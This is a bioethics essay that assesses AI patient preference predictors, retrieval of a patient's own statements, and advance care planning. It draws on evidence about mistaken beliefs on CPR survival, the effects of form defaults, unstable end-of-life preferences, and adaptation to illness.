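Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed for life. In one version, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she couldn't think of anything worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and hooked to a machine. The P4 correctly predicts that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, which shows that she said this recently, to someone she trusted, in a long and thoughtful discussion. Fine-tuning discards that context, and would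 treat a joke the same way. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 still predicts that she would want life support.

In the most realistic version, the evidence of Alice's wishes is mixed. For most of her life, she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Far more of her messages express the old view, so a model trained to predict her next word would probably reproduce it. Training the model more heavily on important sources, as Earp and colleagues suggested, wouldn't help, because both views appear in private conversations from the same period. Marchegiani also asks why the builders wouldn't just read the messages that matter most if they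 already know which ones those are.

This is a good argument against simple fine-tuning, but a predictor can use prompts instead, as the Singapore agent did. Marchegiani objects that years of emails wouldn't fit into a prompt, but software could pick out the relevant ones and pass them to the model with their dates and recipients. The model could then cite the messages behind its prediction.

The dilemma also leaves out evidence that is relevant but weak. Suppose Alice's family thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse life support. They then learn five facts about her, each 1.5 times as likely to be true of someone who would refuse as of someone who would accept. If the facts are independent, the odds of refusal rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. They would count for much less if all five were complaints about the same hospital stay. No single fact would have settled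 the question, and the family might not see how strong the five are together. The small neural network in the kidney-allocation experiment also combined many small clues. A predictor could therefore be useful when there is plenty of evidence but no decisive statement.

Even when there is no personal evidence, whether the P4 is "unhelpful" depends on Marchegiani's second test. A model that falls back on what similar people want does roughly what the Swiss demographic model did, and that model was more accurate than people's partners. It might therefore be useful to anyone who cares only about accuracy. The dilemma is a stronger objection to the claim that the P4 is personal. Alice's family should at least know whether an answer came from her messages or from data about strangers, and Marchegiani says there is not yet a reliable way to find out. Existing methods for tracing a model's output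 to its training data need a lot of computing power or work poorly when the model paraphrases.

### Retrieving what the patient said

Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's messages and records and show the family what she wrote. It would use vector search, in which software converts the doctor's question and each of the patient's texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then returns the texts whose lists are closest to the question's. A search about severe brain damage could find a message about "ending up in a coma" even though the two share no words.

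The retriever would quote each statement verbatim, with its date, its context and a link to the original. It would sort the statements into those for and against treatment, without drawing a conclusion. In Marchegiani's mock-up, the evidence against treating Alice includes her registration as an organ donor and an email to her sister saying that life hooked up to machines is "not living". The evidence for treatment includes a message that she didn't want to leave her children alone, and an email telling a new colleague that her faith was a big part of who she was.

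Sorting the statements involves some interpretation. Organ donation happens after death, and many registered donors would want doctors to do everything possible to keep them alive first. The email about faith supports treatment only if her faith does. Listing the statements by date and letting the family decide whether each one supports treatment would be safer. In the mixed version of Alice's case, the dates would also help her family notice that the doubts were recent.

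A family can check a quotation in a way they can't check a fine-tuned model, but retrieving quotations puts the patient's privacy at risk. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani accepts that this risk is greater for the retriever than for the P4, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

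The retriever also leaves the hardest part to the family. Ms. P's children would have better records, but they would still have to work out what her old conversations meant. Marchegiani sees this as a strength, because a single answer would hide real conflicts in the evidence. That's true, but the hospital still has to decide what to do, and when the patient wrote nothing relevant, the retriever returns nothing.

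### Why a decision counts for more than a prediction

Marchegiani still considers advance directives the gold standard. Florian Funer and Christin Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) gives two reasons for putting a patient's stated choices above even a very accurate prediction. One is that a directive is direct evidence of what the patient wanted after thinking about it, while a prediction is an inference about what she probably wanted.

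The other reason would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Funer and Hempeler take it from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1990 that a directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes one makes a decision and authorises other people to act on it. Wills work the same way, so a model that could predict 99% of them would be no substitute for signing one. If a man leaves his house to his niece, the executor carries out the will instead of looking for better evidence of his wishes.

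This argument shows that a valid directive should outrank a prediction, but it doesn't count against using a prediction when there is no directive. Funer and Hempeler agree that predictors could be valuable in those cases. But they think enthusiasm for prediction is drawing attention and money away from advance care planning, in which people work out and record their wishes for future treatment, often with a professional's help.

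Digital tools already address some obstacles to planning. The website PREPARE for Your Care takes people through their values and helps them produce a document. The DiAD app simulates states of health that users might experience and records how they respond. Some hospital record systems prompt doctors to start the conversation when a patient reaches a certain age or diagnosis, and online registries make it easier to find a directive in an emergency. Funer and Hempeler hope that language models will make these tools more conversational and explain medical information at whatever level a person needs.

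Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which web-based planning programmes improved people's knowledge and communication and led more of them to document their wishes. These results are useful, but they don't show that patients who later lost capacity got the treatment they wanted. Another review found that planning apps in the United States were limited in quality and scope. Funer and Hempeler also warn that a chatbot could oversimplify a choice, invent medical facts, or nudge someone towards a particular answer. If a planning tool did this, it would distort the directive itself, and doctors would still treat that directive as the patient's own decision.

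### Whether a model should replace the surrogate

Truog and Morrison make a different objection in an *NEJM AI* editorial published alongside the Swiss study of resuscitation preferences. They argue against replacing surrogates in decisions about resuscitation. The study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested only how well its models could predict survey answers. Besides predicting what a patient would want, surrogates question the doctors, ask for more time, and notice when the patient's condition no longer resembles the one she used to talk about.

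How much this objection matters depends on the predictor's role. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles: an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that applies unless the surrogate objects, and a "strong default" that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Only the strong default takes much authority from the surrogate. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional and human surrogates to remain responsible for the decision, so they don't propose the replacement that Truog and Morrison oppose. But others have proposed giving an algorithm authority over relatives when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

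Surrogates seem to want help without giving up control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five wouldn't use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. However, a major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions get made. Some interviewees also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. These answers are a reason to keep surrogates involved, but also a reason for patients to write down their wishes, since a surrogate who wants the final say may not follow them.

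### Why earlier planning often fails

One obvious objection to asking patients earlier is that health systems have tried for decades, with limited success. Only about one in three US adults has completed any kind of advance directive, according to a 2017 study that Funer and Hempeler cite. Many people who lose capacity also had no reason to plan. S, for example, was 26 and unlikely to have filled in a form about tube feeding.

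Completing a directive may not be enough either. In 2021 the US palliative care doctors Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argued that advance care planning fails to improve end-of-life care. *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* summarises their reasons. A directive may not be available where doctors need it, its instructions may be too broad or too specific to apply, and surrogates may be unable to carry out the patient's wishes amid complex hospital care. According to *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning*, Morrison thinks that planning works only if eight steps all succeed, which rarely happens in clinical practice. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed for only 43% of patients. The developers of the planning programme in that study reply that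 clinicians could fix many of the failures by helping to record the context of a patient's wishes.

Other researchers read the evidence much more favourably. *Effectiveness of digital tools in promoting advance care planning*, a review protocol, states that planning improves end-of-life care and makes patients more likely to get the care they prefer. McMahan, Hickman and Sudore (2024), in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*, attribute the mixed results partly to differences in how studies define and measure planning. "Planning" can mean anything from a form about resuscitation to a series of conversations over many years. Associations between planning and less aggressive treatment are also hard to interpret, because people who want less treatment may be more likely to plan.

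Earp and colleagues cite the disappointing evidence as a reason to develop the P4 as well. This is reasonable for people who leave no directive, and for directives that don't cover the situation, since a predictor can answer a question the patient never considered. But if busy doctors fail to act on a signed document, it's hard to see why they would act on a prediction. A P4 would also need the patient's data, ideally with permission, and a patient who gives that permission might be willing to answer a few questions about treatment at the same time.

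### Showing the prediction to the patient first

One proposal would use prediction to make asking easier. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could "auto-fill" an advance directive while the person still has capacity to approve or edit the answers. Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a similar P4-assisted living will. Funer and Hempeler also like the idea, and cite a resuscitation algorithm that Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues described in 2022. It would show a person what percentage of people like her would choose resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital was above 30%, so that she could consider whether she agreed.

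Suppose Alice had done this a month before the crash. The P4 predicts, from years of messages about her church's teaching, that she would want life support if she were permanently paralysed. Alice reads the prediction, realises that she no longer believes the teaching, and changes the answer to "no". The system records her answer with the date and the exact scenario.

That "no" is a new preference label. It has authority because Alice gave it, whereas the model's "yes" was an estimate whose authority depended on the model's accuracy. With the right legal formalities, her "no" could become part of her directive. If she had approved the "yes", that would have become her answer too. Developers can use either response as a training example. A correction is especially valuable because the model can learn from it where her old messages give the wrong impression, which neither fine-tuning nor her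 family would have revealed.

Approval is weaker evidence if people tend to accept whatever suggestion they see on the screen, as some participants in the Singapore experiment may have done. Suppose a model predicts that 100 people would all refuse resuscitation, but if asked without a suggestion, 60 would refuse and 40 would accept. If ten of the 40 follow the suggestion, the records will show 70 refusals. The model's apparent accuracy will rise from 60% to 70% even though the model hasn't changed, and a new model trained on those records will predict refusal more often than one trained on answers given without a suggestion.

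Developers could prevent this by asking for the person's own answer first, then showing her the prediction and letting her reconsider. They would use the first answer to test the model and the final one to guide her care. Asking first is less convenient than pre-filling the answers, but they could do it for a few randomly chosen scenarios and pre-fill the rest.

No list of scenarios will cover everything, so Alice could also authorise the P4 to answer for her in situations she hadn't reviewed, much as people appoint a relative to decide for them. Using the model would then be her own decision, which would answer much of the objection that a prediction lacks her authority. But its answer in a new situation would still be a prediction, and she could no longer correct it.

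## Whether stated preferences rest on mistaken beliefs about treatment

Alice could correct the model's prediction because she knew that her faith had changed. She would be much less likely to notice that she had misjudged her medical chances. When someone says she wants resuscitation, her answer depends on how much she values each possible result and how likely she thinks it is. A preference label records only the "yes", so a model trained on these labels learns people's values and their mistaken beliefs together. Adding more people to the training data won't correct this if most of them make the same mistake.

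### What older Swiss adults believe about resuscitation

Most people do seem to overestimate the chance of surviving after CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 1,469 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over, collected in the 2019–20 wave of the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. A paper questionnaire asked people to imagine that their heart or breathing had stopped, and 65.2% said they would wish to be resuscitated. It also asked how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to leave hospital alive after CPR that began outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct band, 0–25%, from the four offered. That band is wide, so even someone who believed the figure was 24% would count as correct.

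Respondents who correctly chose the lowest survival band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation than those who chose a higher one, after adjustment for age, sex, education, health and several other characteristics. People who thought survival was above 50% refused 22 or 23 points less often than people in the lowest band. Those who chose 26–50% refused 8 points less often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

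The survey can't show that the belief caused the choice. A retired nurse may know the odds but dislike CPR because she has seen it done, and someone who had already decided against it may have read about it afterwards. The survival question was also about a typical 70-year-old, whose chances could be quite different from the respondent's. However, Meier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers told patients the odds before asking whether they wanted CPR, and most declined.

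The Swiss models in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* probably learned from the same wave of answers. They were trained on data from the same survey to predict the same choice, and their 1,811 participants could be a subset of the 1,891 people who completed the Swiss questionnaire in 2019–20. If so, roughly nine in ten of the people who supplied the labels were wrong about the odds. The best model's 70.6% accuracy then measures how often it reproduced the participants' answers, including any they would have changed on learning the true figure.

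### The same values with different odds

Suppose Helen values death without resuscitation at 0 and survival at 1. She values death after a failed resuscitation at −0.2, because she would rather die quietly. If *p* is her chance of surviving, then:

EU(resuscitation) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.2) = 1.2*p* − 0.2

This is zero when *p* is 1/6, so resuscitation is worth choosing if her chance of survival is above about 17%.

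| Chance of survival | Expected utility of resuscitation | Helen's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as she believes | 0.52 | Yes |
| 8%, close to the true figure | −0.10 | No |

Helen answers "yes" on the survey. A model trained on the answers of people like her, most of whom share both her values and her mistake, will predict "yes", and researchers who test it against her questionnaire will count that as a success. A model that handles probabilities and values separately would use the 8% from outcome labels and the −0.2 from questions about what she cares about, and would output "no".

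The second model needs a source for Helen's values other than her "yes". Suppose its developers infer her values from that answer and assume that she knew the true odds. Someone who accepts resuscitation at 8% must value a failed attempt at no worse than about −0.09, so the developers would conclude that she minds a failed attempt less than half as much as she does. The model would then recommend resuscitation, and separating probabilities from values would not have helped.

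If the developers know that she believed 60%, they can avoid this mistake, but they learn very little from her "yes". People with very different values would say "yes" at 60%, as long as they value a failed attempt above −1.5. The developers would learn much more from a "no", because someone who refuses resuscitation when she believes it works 60% of the time would also refuse it at 8%.

In a population that overestimates survival, refusals are therefore more reliable than acceptances, and the answers most in doubt are those of the 65.2% who said yes. This holds only for mistakes about the chance of surviving, since a person might also refuse CPR because she wrongly believes that nearly every survivor has severe brain damage.

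Earp and colleagues discuss a related objection from Gligorov and Randall, who argue that a predictor has to reconstruct a patient's beliefs, desires and fears, and how they fit together. Earp and colleagues reply that critics overestimate what human surrogates can do. That may be true, but it doesn't help Helen. Her husband might know that she would refuse if she heard the real figure, but a study that compared his prediction with her questionnaire would count the prediction as wrong.

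### What a structured discussion changed

In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, published in *NEJM Evidence*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) tested what hospital patients choose when doctors explain resuscitation properly. They randomly assigned 206 residents (doctors in training) at six Swiss teaching hospitals to one of two groups, and these residents discussed code status with 2,663 newly admitted patients.

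Residents in one group attended a one-hour workshop on shared decision-making and practised with a simulated patient. They received a checklist and a decision aid with pictures of a patient undergoing CPR and another on a ventilator, and a graph of the likely outcomes. An instructor then accompanied each of them to at least three real discussions and gave feedback. The usual-care group attended a one-hour workshop on general communication skills.

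| | Structured discussion | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Chose no resuscitation | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Still had that order 30 days after discharge | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Decisional conflict (0–100, lower means more certain) | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Knowledge of resuscitation (0–6) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Felt under pressure (0–10) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The 12.8-point gap means that at least one patient in eight would have had a different code status with a doctor from the other group. A developer would see the two groups' hospital records as equally authoritative. Patients who had the structured discussion also knew more and felt surer of their choice, as one would expect if better information had changed their minds.

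But the trial can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the pictures or the doctor's manner. Becker and colleagues didn't collect detailed data on what the doctors said or measure whether patients later regretted their choices. People can also feel certain because somebody has persuaded them. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, an independent appraisal, describes the images as sanitised and says more graphic ones might have had a different effect. It adds that patients answered the follow-up questions within 24 hours, so they had little time to reconsider.

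Some evidence suggests that the information mattered. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, another randomised trial, encouraging seriously ill patients to deliberate for as long as they wished didn't change their choices, so more reflection alone may not explain the Swiss result. But more than half of those patients had already thought about end-of-life care, and the trial didn't test whether giving them a prognosis would have changed their choices.

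It also matters which facts the doctor gives, because a true survival rate alone could lead Helen to the wrong answer. According to Becker and colleagues, fewer than 20% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, and 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological deficits. If Helen hears only "20%", her total is 0.04 and she should say yes. If she also learns about the deficits and values life with them at 0.4, the total becomes 0.12 + 0.032 − 0.16 = −0.008, and she should narrowly say no.

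#### Informed people still disagree

Better information wouldn't make everyone choose the same thing. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, a Swiss national survey, found that 57.2% of these professionals estimated survival after an arrest outside hospital to within five percentage points, and 54.6% would refuse resuscitation for themselves. They know far more about CPR than the older adults in the general survey, 34.8% of whom refused it, but they are still almost evenly divided.

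A predictor that always answered "yes" would be right for 65.2% of the people in the general survey, but for only half of the patients who had the structured discussion. Some of the accuracy of existing models may come from a mistake that most people share. A model trained on informed answers could score lower but be more useful to patients.

### Informing people first or correcting their answers later

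The obvious remedy is to collect labels only after people have heard the facts. Rid and Wendler's survey does a version of this by stating the odds in each hypothetical scenario. The Swiss trial shows that ordinary hospital doctors can do it with real patients after relatively little training, although they reported spending more time on the discussions.

The main drawback is that developers would have to set aside most existing surveys and hospital records and start again with smaller samples. The trial also excluded patients with dementia or delirium, severe frailty, or almost no chance of a good recovery, so labels collected this way would leave out some of the people closest to needing a predictor. Even after the structured discussion, patients were only partly informed, scoring 4.0 out of 6 on average for knowledge.

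A cheaper approach is to ask people what they believe about survival as well as what they want. A model could learn how answers vary with those beliefs, and developers could then set the belief to the true figure when they make a prediction. If the whole 18-point association in the Swiss survey were causal, correcting the 90.7% who were wrong would raise refusals from 34.8% to about 51%. This is close to the 50.0% in the trial, but some of the agreement must be luck, since the trial involved hospital patients with different odds of survival.

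This correction has three weaknesses:

- The association may not be wholly causal. If retired nurses and people who already disliked CPR account for much of it, the correction will produce too many refusals.
- Very few people show the model what an informed answer looks like. In the Swiss survey, 9.3% of the sample is about 137 people. Their band also includes both someone who believes 5% and someone who believes 20%, although Helen would refuse at one and accept at the other.
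- Knowing that 16 more people in every hundred would refuse doesn't reveal which 16. For an individual patient, the correction only lowers the predicted probability of a "yes".

A third option is to ask for the threshold itself, which would make Helen's label "yes above 17%". Earp and colleagues mention a grandfather whose wishes about treatment apply if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. Such a wish doesn't depend on what he believes his chances are. Doctors or an outcome model can estimate the odds at that point, and his wish stays valid if a new therapy improves them.

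This seems the best of the three for decisions that involve a single probability. It is harder to use when several outcomes matter, because Helen's threshold for survival depends on how many survivors have brain damage. Meier and colleagues also warn that some respondents may find probabilities hard to understand. Someone who has never thought about the question may say 20% because it sounds reasonable, but 40% if the example on the form is 50%.

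### When the form changes the answer

All three remedies assume that people have stable values underneath their mistaken beliefs. Experiments with advance directives cast some doubt on this. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 132 seriously ill patients with incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer. Each patient received a legally valid directive with the comfort-oriented choices already ticked, the life-extending choices already ticked, or nothing ticked. Patients could cross out any choice they disagreed with. The results below are for the 94 patients whose completed forms the researchers analysed.

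| Choices already ticked | Chose comfort as the main goal | Refused CPR | Refused a feeding tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 42% | 54% |
| None | 61% | 32% | 45% |
| Life extension | 43% | 20% | 26% |

These patients had similar illnesses and were offered the same treatments, yet the ticked boxes changed the share who refused CPR by 22 percentage points. That is a larger change than the structured discussion produced in Switzerland, although this trial was far smaller. So a large change in people's answers after a discussion isn't, by itself, evidence that they have become better informed.

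The researchers then phoned the patients, explained the defaults, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned a form reconsidered, and neither changed a treatment choice. Patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care and construct an answer when asked. People rarely make these choices and seldom find out whether they chose well, so they have had little chance to develop firm views.

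The default sways many patients, but not all of them. If nobody rejects an option because it is already ticked, the figures imply that about 43% of patients would choose comfort on either form, 23% would choose it on neither, and the remaining 34% would choose whichever option was ticked. A larger trial by Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, randomised 515 patients at 20 clinics. Among the 264 who returned valid directives, 63.5% chose comfort care when it was the default and 37.5% when life extension was. On the same assumption, about a quarter of those patients would choose whichever option was ticked.

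The larger trial also followed patients for a median of 18 months and found no differences in clinical outcomes. The forms changed patients' recorded preferences but did not measurably change how long they spent out of hospital, where they died or how they rated their quality of life. A preference model trained on those records would partly learn which form each clinic used, whereas a model trained on the outcomes would be largely unaffected by the choice of form. This is an advantage of outcome labels, but a limited one, because outcomes don't show which kind of care a patient wanted.

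The wording and order of options can have similar effects even when no box is ticked in advance. The Swiss survey asked people to choose between resuscitation and no resuscitation, without mentioning comfort care. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have thought they would be abandoned if they refused CPR. Halpern and colleagues point out that a widely used American directive lists "I want to have life support" first in each of its scenarios, and that people tend to choose the first option.

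Because no form is neutral, developers could randomly vary the wording, order and defaults when they collect labels, and record which version each person saw. The model could then estimate how much an answer depends on the form. It could make a confident prediction for a patient who resembles people who refuse CPR on every version. If the patient instead resembles people who keep whichever option is already ticked, the output should state that there may be no settled preference to predict, so the family knows not to rely on the result.

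### Correcting a wish and overruling it

Informed preference, meaning what a patient wants once she understands the options and their likely results, is a better target for substituted judgement than an uninformed answer. If Helen could take part in the decision, a doctor would tell her the odds, so predicting her questionnaire answer would reproduce a mistake that good care should have corrected. But it is hard to decide which conversation with a doctor to imagine. Half the patients who spoke with one group of Swiss doctors refused resuscitation, compared with 37.2% of those who spoke with the other group.

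Doctors may also call a wish uninformed because they disagree with it. *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* notes that language can encourage families to forgo CPR when its burdens outweigh its benefits, but whether the burdens outweigh the benefits depends on the patient's values. Suppose George wants his children to know that everyone tried, and values death after a failed attempt at 0, the same as death without one. For him, any chance of survival makes resuscitation worthwhile. He may also believe that the chance is 60%, so his survey answers look the same as Helen's. A model that corrected his belief but gave him Helen's value of −0.2 would change his "yes" to a "no", and he might die as a result, even though his mistaken belief had made no difference to his choice.

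The arithmetic also doesn't establish which error is preferable. At 8% survival, resuscitating Helen leaves her 0.10 worse off by her own values, and failing to resuscitate George leaves him 0.08 worse off. The case for honouring George's "yes" has to rest on his authority to make the decision.

Correcting a mistaken belief can also turn a refusal into a "yes". Suppose a man refuses CPR in writing because he thinks it works 1% of the time, when it would have a 40% chance of working for him. A model aimed at informed preferences might predict that he would accept. Yet many people who would readily correct Helen's "yes" would object to resuscitating this man against his written refusal. They could reasonably reply that the right to refuse treatment is stronger than any right to demand it. But if hospitals corrected only requests for treatment, every correction would lead to less care. Some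 of the surrogates interviewed about predictors already feared that hospitals would use the predictors to deny expensive treatment, and this policy would give them good reason to.

A more defensible rule is to correct the training data but leave patients' own decisions alone. If a patient never decided, the model can predict what she would want after a good explanation, because any prediction has to assume something about what she knows. A possible mistake in a decision she did make is a reason to talk to her again while she is still able to discuss it. Helen's doctor can tell her about the 8% and ask what she wants now. If she still says yes, −0.2 was the wrong number for her, and developers should train on her new answer.

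## Whether the patient's earlier wishes or later judgement should count

Helen's doctor might change her mind by telling her the odds. Illness can also change people's minds, because living with a condition may be very different from imagining it. A man who always said he would rather die than depend on a dialysis machine may rate his life as good after two years on one. A woman may agree to an operation and later wish she had refused. For patients like these, the two kinds of label conflict. The man's preference label records what he wanted before he fell ill, while his later quality-of-life rating records what he thinks now, so builders who train on only one of them are choosing which judgement counts.

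Whether earlier wishes or later judgement counts can determine the treatment. Martin refuses life support because he values life with severe cognitive disability at −0.6, and given his odds, life support is the better choice only if he values that life above −0.4. If he survived and came to value it at −0.3, life support would have been right by his later values but wrong by his present ones.

### How often people change their minds

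The conflict would matter less if people seldom changed their minds. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's preferences over time. Only 24 had enough data to calculate what share of preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of those the share was above 70%. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were generally more consistent than older adults without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were also more stable than requests for it, which is another reason to trust a recorded refusal more than a recorded request.

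Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that some research finds only 70% of end-of-life preferences to be stable. In the 2014 review, most of the usable studies found stability above 70%; the figure was not an average.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

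The more often researchers ask, the more likely a patient is to change their answer at least once. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, perhaps after a bad night. If researchers ask twice, 18% of people will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, 52% will. The share rises by about seven percentage points per extra interview, which matches what Murali and colleagues found across the 15 better studies. How long the studies lasted made no measurable difference, which also fits temporary fluctuation better than a slow change in values. But fluctuation on this scale can't explain all of the change, since in three of the ten studies with the most change, researchers had asked only twice.

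A Yale study described in NEJM Clinician also suggests that many changes in patients' wishes are temporary. Researchers interviewed 189 people aged 60 and over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease at least every four months for up to three years. They asked whether the patients would accept very burdensome treatment, or risk disability, to avoid death. Many gave inconsistent answers over time even when their health was stable.

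Some changes in preference have identifiable causes. In studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards quality of life over length of life, and patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive treatment. Neither age nor sex predicted who would change in any study that tested them, so a model with only basic demographic data could not easily identify the answers most likely to go out of date. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues followed 104 patients for *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, and 32% changed their preference at least once, in no consistent direction, so developers could not simply adjust everyone's answers one way either.

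Asking about general goals instead of particular treatments doesn't solve the problem either. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six goals were to them. At least 80% were consistent about each of five goals, including comfort and independence, but only 61% were consistent about extending life. Predicting whether a patient would want a ventilator depends most on how important that goal is to them.

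Developers could ask each person about their preferences several times, record their mood and health each time, and average the answers so that one bad night has less effect. But if a patient's view changes permanently after she falls ill, an average of her old and new answers may describe something she never wanted.

### How people rate a life with illness

People with serious illnesses and disabilities often rate their lives higher than others expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites the study by Albrecht and Devlieger that named the paradox. In that study, 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

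The average gap is smaller than in these examples. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011), a meta-analysis, combined 30 studies that asked both patients and other people to value states of health. Overall, patients' values were higher by 0.20 standard deviations, a small difference. The gap was 0.14 when both groups valued the same written description and 0.67 when patients valued their own health. Peeters suggests that people may value a state more once it is theirs. A short description may also leave out the friends, work and habits that make life with the condition worth living.

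The results also depended on how people were asked. In a time trade-off, people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would give up two years out of ten values their condition at 0.8. On this measure, patients' values were 0.05 higher than other people's on average, but 0.24 higher in the three studies where patients rated their own health. Martin would still refuse life support if his value rose by 0.05, to −0.55, but would narrowly accept it if his value rose by 0.24, to −0.36.

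Neither figure necessarily applies to Martin, because a person with severe cognitive disability may be unable to do a time trade-off. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* argues that poor function doesn't show that a patient's well-being is low. But if a patient can't report how her life is going, neither her doctors nor a model can find out from a questionnaire.

### Mispredicting one's own feelings

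Part of the gap arises because healthy people expect illness to feel worse than it does. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) provides the clearest evidence. It compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments each day, and they rated how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This avoided relying on people's memory of their week.

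| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week, given beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| When imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| When imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy group's measured mood was only 0.13 better than the dialysis patients', and the difference was not statistically significant. Healthy people thought they would feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, whereas the patients felt fairly good. The patients made a similar mistake, thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill.

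These patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and the study excluded people with dementia. Only 35% of the eligible patients who were asked agreed to take part, although those who declined but answered a short questionnaire reported a similar mood to that of participants. The results are good evidence about people who have settled into dialysis, but weaker evidence about the first weeks of treatment or about patients who stopped treatment and died.

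Researchers disagree about why healthy people misjudge life with a disability. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes two explanations. Healthy people may focus on what a disability would change and overlook what would stay the same, or they may underestimate how well they would adapt. Riis and colleagues favour the second explanation and cite evidence that the first is less plausible.

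People don't adapt to everything, however. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients adapted when the colostomy was permanent, but not when surgeons might later reverse it. So two people with the same physical condition may give different ratings because one is still waiting for it to end. A model given only the diagnosis and the rating would lack the information that explains the difference.

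### Whether the rating scale has moved

A higher rating doesn't always mean a better life, because illness can change how a person uses the rating scale. This is one form of response shift. Suppose a woman rates her mobility at 70 out of 100 before a stroke. A year later she walks much less well but still rates it at 70, because she now compares herself with other people who have had strokes. A model trained on the change in her score would learn that the stroke had no effect on her mobility.

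Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a study that tested whether patients had merely become more generous raters. Researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate those illnesses and 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients did not give the other circumstances higher scores, and they ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the rest. Another experiment tested whether patients were claiming to be happier than they were. People with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller said the survey came from their clinic or from university researchers with no apparent interest in their illness.

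Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that most of the effect is real adaptation. Some recalibration does happen. For example, older and younger people mean different things by "perfect health".

In other cases, the person's idea of a good life changes instead of the scale. *Whom should we ask?* collects arguments about whose health ratings are more accurate, including that illness can lead people to a different understanding of health, which they see as more insightful. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who use feeding tubes, found that when asked about quality of life, they reported the good things they still experienced. They didn't weigh good against bad or compare their lives with life before the illness.

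If a patient now means something different by the same number, developers can try to correct her rating. But if her values have changed, the rating may be accurate, and no statistical correction can establish whether her old or new values should guide treatment.

### Why a good rating doesn't imply consent

The bridging premise, which treats a patient's later rating as a guide to what she would choose, fails even for patients who have adapted.

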